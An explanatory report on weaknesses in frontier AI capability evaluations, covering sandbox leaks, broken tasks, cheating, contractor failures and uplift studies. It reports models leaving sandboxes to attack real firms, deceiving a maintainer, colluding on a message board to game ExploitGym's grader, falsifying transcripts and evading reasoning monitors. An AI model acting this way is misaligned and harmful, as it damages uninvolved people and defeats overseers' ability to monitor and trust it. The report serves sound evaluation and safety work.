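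The replays have their own weakness, since they really are simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They also think Claude Opus 5.5 may have done better than earlier Claude models partly because it more often suspected its alignment was being tested.

Anthropic had the same difficulty. In its simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the test can't establish how often they would do the same to a real target.

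Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right as a warning, because Mythos 5 also produced such output when its targets were real. But using the 30% to estimate how often a model would harm real people would be a mistake.

### Realism against containment

The best argument for internet access is that a closed test can produce a false negative. Real attackers download tools, read documentation and look up recently discovered flaws. If a model fails only because it can't do the same, the developer may release it with safeguards too weak to protect the public from attackers who give it internet access.

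Realistic tests can also reveal behaviour that artificial ones miss. Anthropic did not learn from its pre-release checks that Mythos 5 was capable of misconduct this severe, partly because it had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. AISI learned that the model used deception against real people only because it had given the agents a realistic environment.

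Neither the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive nor the companies that lost data had agreed to take part in a test. Evaluators run these tests because they don't yet know what a model can do, and they run them with its safeguards off, so they have little reason to assume it will behave well toward people outside the test. The risk also grows with each generation of models, so a level of access that was reasonable last year may not be now.

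Newer models won't necessarily behave better. Anthropic's later models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in simulations, but AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Containment can also improve the measurement. In a closed environment, the evaluator knows what help was available, and one run can't leave anything behind for the next. The evaluator can also recreate much of the realism of an open environment. If agents need the internet mainly to download tools, as AISI's did, staff can copy the tools and their documentation into the sandbox or allow connections to a few approved sites. This works less well for tasks that require broad searches for recent information.

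A sensible default is to keep the environment closed and require the evaluator to justify each exception. Evaluators can test how much a closed environment lowers scores by running the same tasks twice, once with a stock of approved tools and once with a wider connection under close supervision. If the scores were similar, there would be little reason to accept the extra risk of the wider connection.

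### Anthropic's requirements for testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. In August it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, most of which correspond to a specific failure from July. Anthropic says it follows the same practices, and it has since let the evaluations resume.

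| Practice | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and keep API keys outside it | Test machines had an open connection |
| Verify the configuration before every evaluation | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked the connection |
| Before testing, have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision | OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about |
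| Confirm that the task has a solution | Agents look elsewhere when they can't complete a task as intended |
| State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in the prompt | Anthropic's and AISI's prompts had not set these limits |
| Monitor reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of scope | Anthropic and AISI learned of the behaviour only after it had happened |

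The supervised escape attempt is itself risky, because the evaluator is asking an unreleased model to break out of its sandbox. Anthropic therefore wants testers to run the attempt without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, and to tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds.

Anthropic also asks evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the environment in a way that would make the claim false. Instructions also make results easier to interpret, because a model that goes online after reading one has disobeyed it, regardless of what the model inferred about its environment.

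Live monitoring works only if the monitor does not simply accept the model's own account of events. When Anthropic ran several monitors on the incident transcripts, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads the chain of thought after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Network traffic, which is what alerted AISI, is harder for a model to explain away.

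A monitor that ends runs by mistake can lower the score, just as crashes can, so evaluators need to record stopped runs separately from failures.

The requirements also give Anthropic more influence over independent tests. If an evaluator wants internet access, Anthropic will work with it to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. Anthropic has a legitimate interest in this, since its model could cause damage. But it could use this process to block a test that might embarrass it. Publishing an explanation for each refusal would help outsiders judge whether Anthropic refused for safety reasons.

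OpenAI responded similarly. CyberScoop reports that the company planned to review its procedures for outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access and when it stops a run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented sandboxing as one of several layers of protection, along with alignment, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring.

### AISI's security changes

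AISI committed to making three changes before it resumed its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced that it had made them with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluation work. It described this as the first phase.

The first change was to tighten control of internet access. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, but not in its cyber ranges. Staff must now justify internet access. This addresses both the open connection and the outdated judgement behind it, because someone has to reconsider the risk for each new test.

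AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action during an evaluation. With such monitoring, AISI might have stopped Mythos 5 on 25 July instead of three days later.

The last change is to how AISI designs its tests. Staff are to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and to limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route. Before July, AISI relied partly on the models' training to keep them within limits that AISI had never stated. AISI (2026) now says that the environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

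The work took about two months, during which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. An institute often has only days to test a model before release, so a pause that long can make it miss the chance. Checking the connections and setting up a monitor before the first run would take far less time.

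## Broken tasks, setup errors and cheating

A well-isolated sandbox can still contain a task that nobody could complete, or one that a model can pass without the skill the evaluator wants to measure. The first defect lowers scores and the second raises them, so they can cancel out and leave a total that looks reasonable.

### How defects move a score

If a task has no solution, or the target computer is offline when the model tries to attack it, the model cannot succeed. The grader still records a failure, as it does after a crash, and this lowers the score. The score is raised if the answer is available online, the model can read the code that checks its work, or the model starts with more access than the evaluator intended.

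Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 20 of them unsolvable, and a model can solve 60% of the other 80. It scores 48%. If it also finds leaked answers to 12 tasks it could not otherwise pass, it scores 60%, which happens to match its true success rate on the working tasks. An evaluator who looked only at the total would see nothing wrong. But an equally capable model that didn't use the leaked answers would score 48% and look weaker.

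Unsolvable tasks also encourage cheating, because a model that can't find the intended solution may keep looking for some other way to pass.

### Impossible tasks in ExploitGym

OpenAI's models were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the benchmark has 869 tasks, each pairing a program with a specific real-world vulnerability that the model is supposed to exploit.

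Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), calls a task impossible if nobody can exploit the program through the specified vulnerability. ExploitGym's developers included such tasks unintentionally. A real flaw in a program doesn't always give an attacker any control over it, and it can be hard to tell whether a particular flaw does.

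Published accounts put the report's estimate at roughly 30–40% of the target programs. If the same share of tasks were impossible, a model that solved every solvable task would score 60–70%. A model that scored 45% would have solved 64–75% of the solvable tasks.

A gap in the scoring could have inflated the results. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the grader to check whether they had used the specified vulnerability, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version did not check this. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks, so in principle they could have passed every task without exploiting any program.

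They instead spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through a message board that some of them had set up. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. About 700 agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the grader worked than to steal answers. Some agents also used the board to help each other find genuine solutions, so even an honest success might not show what one agent could do alone.

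### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's estimated 50% time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

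| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. Seven months earlier, whether cheating counted as failure or success changed the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by only about 40%.

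The estimates can differ this much because they depend heavily on a few long tasks. For example, suppose a model makes eight attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It succeeds without cheating in two, fails in two and cheats in four. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 75% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon could therefore be below 40 hours, at 40 hours or above it. If it is above, the evaluator has to extrapolate unless there are longer tasks that show where the model's success rate falls to half.

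Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do tasks it might have solved honestly, so the resulting 11.3-hour estimate is probably too low, unless METR missed a lot of cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it didn't show and gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

Leaving out the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The remaining tasks may also be the ones that were easy enough for the model to do without cheating, which would make the estimate too high.

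METR endorsed none of the three figures. A developer with a danger threshold of 100 hours could have used the same runs to argue that the model was well below or well above it.

### AISI's study of cheating

AISI's broader July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, says a model cheats when it acts outside a task's scope or against the task's rules to reach its goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't allow. AISI counts failed attempts too, and doesn't assume that the model intended to deceive anyone.

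AISI found attempted cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and all five models in the study did it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

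If AISI ran the other models about as many times as GPT-5.4, chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less.

Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

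AISI used a language model as a monitor to find the cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had found. The monitor could still miss some attempts, so AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, because they didn't consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning also missed many cases. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a prohibited action in 40% of cases.

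These rates don't show how much cheating would have inflated the models' scores, since many attempts to cheat may have failed. A failed attempt can even lower a score by using up the model's token budget.

### Extra starting access on Zero Energy

An evaluator's mistake can also make a task easier without any cheating. This happened on Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range AISI has built, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this range has no deliberately planted way in, unlike The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

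AISI meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network. Instead, a router misconfiguration let them reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The models still had no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

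Because of the error, the result doesn't show whether either Astra model could break into this network from outside. It is still strong evidence of what they could do from the position they had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds at least 78% of the time from that position. If it got past the outer machines only half the time, it would succeed from outside in at least 39% of attempts.

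The extra access didn't make the rest of the task easy. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though it presumably had the same access, since the fault was in the range itself. To take control of the research systems, the Astra models had to form and test their own hypotheses and build or repair tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. Real attackers also often get a foothold in other ways, such as with a stolen password, before they face the internal defences.

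The error matters more for a claim about a complete attack, because a model that starts with a foothold has skipped part of the attack. AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. According to Thesis9, one criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

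Other features of the range made it easier to attack than a well-defended company. Nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well with the range's virtual machines. But Zorz reports that AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was tested from 10 to 13 November. The model's median run took 15.4 hours, so AISI would have had little time in those four days to repair the range and start again, even if it had noticed the error at once. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from an existing foothold separately.

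### Clues that reveal a test

What a model learns from the sandbox can also affect its score. An agent that works out who is testing it, as one did in AISI's April 2026 sandbox experiment, may be able to look up that organisation's published tasks or its grading methods. It can then aim to satisfy the grader instead of solving the task, which could raise its score without an increase in ability.

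Recognising a test can also lower a model's score. The model might deliberately underperform, or it might misjudge how the evaluator will grade it, as many of the ExploitGym agents did.

A capability test can work well even when the model recognises it as a test. Any model that has to find a hidden flag can probably tell that it is doing an exercise, and it may perform at its best for that reason. Recognition causes more trouble when it varies between models, or between runs of the same model, because scores may then differ for reasons unrelated to capability.

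Some clues are easy to remove. Evaluators can use neutral names for accounts, folders and machines, and keep their own documents out of the sandbox. They can then have an agent find out whatever it can about its surroundings, as AISI did, and remove the clues it found. It is much harder to hide that a simulated company has no real staff or customers.

### Fault of the test or finding about the model

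People disagree about how much of the blame for cheating belongs to the test. The software developer Simon Willison calls the impossible tasks in ExploitGym the "instigating factor" in the Hugging Face incident. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. It also says reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task, is common in training and evaluations. METR thinks harness prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

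The test was therefore part of the cause, but it doesn't fully explain the behaviour. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for another way to pass, but it doesn't require the agent to attack another company. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

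Models also cheat when a task can be solved as intended. AISI's tasks normally have a defined solution, yet models tried to cheat in about 8–14% of runs. AISI concludes that how a developer trains a model, including its alignment training, strongly affects how often it cheats.

A run in which the model cheats can reveal both a defect in the test and a fault in the model. To measure capability, the evaluator needs to repair the defect. But the cheating is also a finding about how the model behaves, so the report should include the run even if the score excludes it.

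Cheating can also be evidence of a capability, though not the one the task was meant to measure. A model that fails to hack its target but hacks the grader has still shown some hacking ability, and a cyber evaluator who records only "failed" loses useful information about the danger. But a model that finds the answer to a biology question online has shown little except that it can search.

Evaluators can learn more about why a model cheated by repairing the task and running it again. If the model then solves it without cheating, the original defect was probably an important cause of the earlier cheating. If the model looks for another loophole even though it has a fair chance of solving the task, its own tendencies probably explain more of the cheating.

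### Checking tasks, transcripts and scores

The best proof that a task is solvable is a solution that works in the same environment and from the same starting point the model is given. Running that solution shortly before the test would also show whether the target is online. If the model fails, rerunning the solution can show whether something broke in the meantime.

Requiring a known solution would force evaluators to discard tasks that nobody has solved yet, some of which may be the only ones hard enough to challenge the best models. In Zero Energy, for example, AISI had planted no way in, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone could have meant that the range was impossible. The Astra models' successes proved that it could be solved from inside the network, but not that it could be solved from AISI's intended starting point. Evaluators can still use tasks without a known solution if they report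 the results separately and don't treat failure as evidence of safety.

Transcript review catches defects that checks before a run miss. Failed runs can reveal missing tools or broken targets, and successful runs can reveal leaked answers. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. It acknowledges that these reviews take time and could become harder to do under pressure to test models quickly.

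Software can narrow down what people need to read. AISI has released two free tools for this, Inspect Scout and Transect. Transect is meant to help evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to look at closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. People still need to confirm what an automated monitor finds. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they rejected the findings of METR's monitor in almost half of the runs it had flagged.

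Very large evaluations are harder to review. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of API credits and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed more elaborate ones. Evaluators therefore also need records that the agent can't alter, such as network logs stored outside the sandbox.

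Evaluators should settle the scoring rules before the first run. Otherwise they could choose, perhaps unintentionally, whichever treatment of cheating gives the result they expect. The rules should cover what counts as cheating, how it affects the score and what happens to tasks that turn out to be faulty. The prompt should give the model the same rules that the grader enforces.

When an evaluator finds cheating, it learns the most by closing the loophole and repeating the run, so that the model has to make an honest attempt. This would have been more useful for GPT-5.6 Sol than any of the three ways of scoring the original runs, although a model that cheats often may find another loophole. If there is no time to repeat runs, the evaluator can publish the score under each scoring rule, as METR did, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the rule.

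## Contractors, partner firms and human participants

Few evaluators make every part of a test themselves. When a task is broken or a machine has a connection it shouldn't have, another organisation may be responsible, and the people who interpret the score may know too little about that organisation's work to notice the problem.

### What evaluators buy in

| Part of the evaluation | Typical supplier | How the supplier can change the result |
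|---|---|---|
| Test environments | Specialist firms such as Irregular | An unsolvable task lowers the score, and extra access raises it |
| Expert red-teaming | Security firms, scientists hired by the hour | Less skilled or hurried testers find fewer weaknesses |
| Grading | Subject experts who write rubrics or mark answers | A lenient rubric makes weak answers look dangerous |
| Human comparison scores and times | Paid professionals | Weak or unmotivated professionals make the model look better |
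| Participants in uplift studies | Recruitment firms, universities | Participants may differ from the people who pose the threat |

A model's lead over experts can depend heavily on which experts are chosen. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the best models up to 60% above its expert baseline on open-ended biology questions. The experts scored 38%, so a model with that lead scored about 61%. UK AISI defined experts as people with doctorates or professionals it considered equivalent, such as someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist would probably do worse than a bench scientist on questions about laboratory technique, so changing the mix of experts would change the same model's lead.

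### What Anthropic and Irregular each assumed

Anthropic uses outside partners because they offer more varied environments than it could build alone and can assess its models independently. In the tests behind its four incidents, Irregular built the scenarios and machines, which had internet access, while Anthropic supplied the prompt telling Claude that it had none.

Anthropic assumed that the machines had no internet access. It is less clear what Irregular assumed. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. According to this source, such evaluations typically have internet access, and the two sides had different ideas of how they would run. But in November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, described a simple configuration mistake. He said that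 nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

A written specification would prevent a misunderstanding but might not prevent a configuration mistake. Checking the connection before each evaluation would catch both, and either company could have done it. Anthropic acknowledges that live monitoring would also have helped, and that both companies could have read more transcripts or network logs. Because Irregular had chosen the fictional target's name, it was better placed to check whether a real company used it. Anthropic was better placed to ask Irregular to confirm the sentence about internet access, which Anthropic had written.

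Two organisations should catch more faults than one if each does its own checks. If each independently had an 80% chance of catching a fault, they would catch 96% of faults between them, but they would catch none if each left the check to the other.

The earliest known incident caused by the fault dates from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find the first suspicious transcripts until 23 July. It stopped its cyber evaluations that day. Irregular, which had built the environments, learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, its customer, on 27 July and told OpenAI two days later.

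The developers differed in how they publicly assigned responsibility. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Meta attributed its own incident to an error by its testing partner, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) still asked the developer about its containment, its real-time detection of anomalies, and who authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

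The letter seems right to start with the developer. Only the developer can decide to hand over a model without its usual safeguards, and it can refuse to do so until the supplier has shown that the environment is closed. That doesn't excuse the supplier, which knows its own machines best. The legal position is unsettled. For *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any affected organisation was considering legal action, and none answered.

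METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents may clarify who knew what. Anthropic agreed to an initial period of eight weeks, which they can extend together, and is letting its staff share confidential information with METR.

### Irregular's account

Irregular published its own findings, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in mid-August. The paper concentrates on a scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name. They normally check that nobody uses such a name, but this time they missed a little-known real domain with that name. The instructions gave the model the simulated target's internal addresses, and in most runs the model kept to them. In a handful, it targeted the real domain instead.

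Irregular says such cases occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It runs at least thousands of simulations before a release. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of producing at least one case.

The firm usually has 48 to 72 hours to return results. If a run took 34 hours, like the longest in Anthropic's incidents, a reviewer who waited for it to finish might have a day or less to read it. Monitoring is also harder than in an ordinary company, because a model doing what the test asks looks like an intruder, and standard tools flag nearly everything. This is a good explanation for missing the attacks in the logs but a weaker one for the open connection, because blocking outside traffic doesn't require telling permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

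The two companies' accounts also conflict. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may mean that the incidents shared one underlying fault, but the clash of names explains only some of them. For example, it had nothing to do with the software package that Mythos 5 published.

Irregular plans to agree on the setup of each test with its customers and document it, which would directly address the misunderstanding. It will also repeat its name checks, because someone can register a matching domain after the first check. It also plans more manual review, an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and a pre-agreed framework for sharing transcripts after an incident.

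### One supplier for four developers

OpenAI, Meta and Google had incidents in Irregular's environments too. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that these incidents reflect a problem with managing a supplier rather than what models can do, because they came from one misconfigured environment and not from four companies separately losing control of their models. The incidents are indeed not four independent failures of containment, but they are still evidence about the models, some of which carried on after recognising that a target was real.

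Suppose four developers each use a different supplier, and each supplier has an independent 10% chance of a serious fault. The chance that all four developers are affected is 0.01%, compared with 10% if they share one supplier. The expected number of affected developers is 0.4 either way, and sharing lowers the chance that any developer is affected from 34% to 10%. However, a fault in a shared supplier affects all four developers, so it can't be noticed by seeing that one developer's results differ from the others'.

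If several developers use the same flawed scenario, their models may all get misleadingly low scores on the same skill, and the agreement could be mistaken for confirmation. Government evaluations may not be an independent check, because Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* says the firm designs evaluations for governments too.

When developers share a supplier, one practical advantage is that a single discovery can protect all of them. Anthropic's search led Irregular to warn its other affected customers within days. If the work had been split among four suppliers, three of them might never have looked for similar problems.

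Developers have few alternatives to Irregular. According to 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC reporting, one industry executive names Irregular, METR and Apollo Research as among the small number of organisations with the skills for this work. Neither METR nor Apollo is a direct substitute, because METR focuses on autonomy and Apollo on deception. OpenAI continued to use Irregular after the incidents, and the firm tested GPT-6 Astra.

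### OpenAI's review of outside testing

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its incident at Irregular along with the two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests. It said it would review its approach to outside testing in the following weeks. The review was to cover how OpenAI:

- identifies which evaluations carry higher risk
- agrees the scope of a test with the evaluator
- assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards
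- sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop a run
- hears about incidents and escalates them.

A clear expectation of isolation, with proof that the environment was isolated, would have addressed the case involving Irregular. In AISI's case, OpenAI would have needed to examine the decision to allow internet access and agree on what the agents could do online.

OpenAI also said it would bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to strengthen shared practices. Common rules would help a firm like Irregular, which otherwise has to satisfy several customers with different ideas of a safe test. Anthropic has published the practices it asks testers to adopt, but OpenAI's announcement named topics without giving specific terms, so outsiders can't yet tell whether its rules are stricter or looser than Anthropic's.

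### How the handling of people changes an uplift study

Most uplift studies randomly assign who gets the model, so a difference between large groups should reflect the model's help. This depends on whom the researchers recruit and what the participants actually do.

Recruitment determines whose uplift the study measures. Biology students might gain less than complete novices because they already know the basics, or more because they can recognise a good answer. Volunteers who use chatbots every day will get more out of a model than people who have never tried one, though an hour of training in prompting could narrow that gap. Pay can also affect the result, because someone on a flat fee may give up on a tedious step that a determined attacker would repeat for weeks.

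Dropout can hide an effect completely. In a study with 100 people in each group, 20 might succeed with the model and 10 without it. If 50 frustrated people leave the group without the model, and the researchers count only those who finish, both groups have a success rate of 20%. Researchers can avoid this error by counting everyone assigned to each group.

Some participants also ignore their instructions. Some of those given the model barely use it, and some in the control group use AI anyway. Suppose the model raises the true success rate from 10% to 20%. If a quarter of the people given the model don't use it, and 40% of the control group secretly do, the measured rates are 17.5% and 14%. The measured gain is then 3.5 percentage points instead of 10, and the study would need about eight times as many people to detect it reliably.

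Banning chatbots may not be enough to keep AI out of the control group, since search engines now show AI-written answers on ordinary results pages. Researchers can block these answers, but they then compare the new model with an internet that few people still use. The control group should have no AI if the study measures how much danger AI adds overall, but it should have the models that are already public if the study measures what one more release adds.

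Paskov and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies, in fields that included biosecurity and cybersecurity. The interviewees described models that changed quickly, control conditions that shifted, and participants whose skill with AI varied and grew. Methods that work well in drug trials, where the drug stays the same throughout, work less well under these conditions.

### Writing a protocol and doing the work

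In a UK AISI study, non-experts tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some with leading models and others with only the internet. The group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds differ from probabilities, so the success rate implied by odds 4.7 times as high depends on the internet group's rate. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with AI would be 54%, or 2.7 times as high. If 50% had succeeded, the rate with AI would be 82%. Either would be a large improvement at writing protocols. UK AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacks an essential component. It has also tested selected protocols in a real laboratory.

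In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices do laboratory work themselves. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned the novices to work with language models or with the internet alone on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance.

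| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest harm and a large benefit.

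The percentages for the whole workflow represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, too few to rule out a serious effect. A study would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent virologists in one summer, but weak evidence that they gave no help to the few who were close to succeeding.

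The need for hands-on skill could plausibly explain the gap between the two studies. A model can supply the text of a protocol, but a novice still has to keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong. The studies also used different people, tasks and measures, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from hands-on skill. Both studies predate the models of 2026.

### When nobody wants to be in the control group

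METR has had particular trouble with control groups. In a 2025 trial, it paid 16 experienced software developers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

This study measured productivity rather than a dangerous skill, but the same method is relevant to measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and explained in February 2026 why it was changing the design. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

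AI probably helps most with these tasks, so leaving them out would make it look less useful. Developers who had been in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger. A similar problem could affect studies of dangerous capabilities, as people who rely on AI become less willing to spend weeks without it.

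### How METR gets human completion times

METR's time horizons depend on how long its tasks take people. METR hires professionals with relevant skills, gives them much the same instructions and environment as the model, and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt. For example, successes after 4 and 16 hours give a task length of 8 hours. For some tasks METR has no measured time and uses an estimate.

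Using only successful attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed the longest tend to give up. Unfamiliarity makes tasks look longer. When METR tried this method on real issues from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor ten hours might therefore take an insider between half an hour and two hours. A time horizon of ten hours describes work by a capable newcomer, and a company thinking of replacing its own experts would need to adjust it.

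Long tasks matter most for the strongest models, but they rarely have measured times because each attempt is expensive and attempts fail more often. At an illustrative $100 an hour, one 40-hour attempt costs $4,000. If half of all attempts fail, three successes per task cost about $24,000, or $480,000 for 20 tasks. METR would also have to find experts who can spare a full week. When it expanded its task set in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only a few had measured times.

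UK AISI avoids this expense by asking experts to estimate how long its software and cyber tasks would take. It found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months up to mid-2025. If the experts consistently guess half the true time, the measured task lengths are all half what they should be, but the doubling time is still correct. If they underestimate long tasks more than short ones, the measured doubling time is too long and progress has been faster than it appears.

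### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Developers sometimes ask their own employees what a model can do instead of measuring it. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff when it judged that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In Anthropic's final count, none of the 16 thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

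Five of the 16 respondents first gave answers suggesting that it could, or that it would within three months. The system card for Opus 4.6 reports that Anthropic went back to these five, and that each had either meant an easier or different threshold or took a more pessimistic view on reflection. Each correction may have been right, but rechecking only the alarming answers tends to bias a survey toward a reassuring result.

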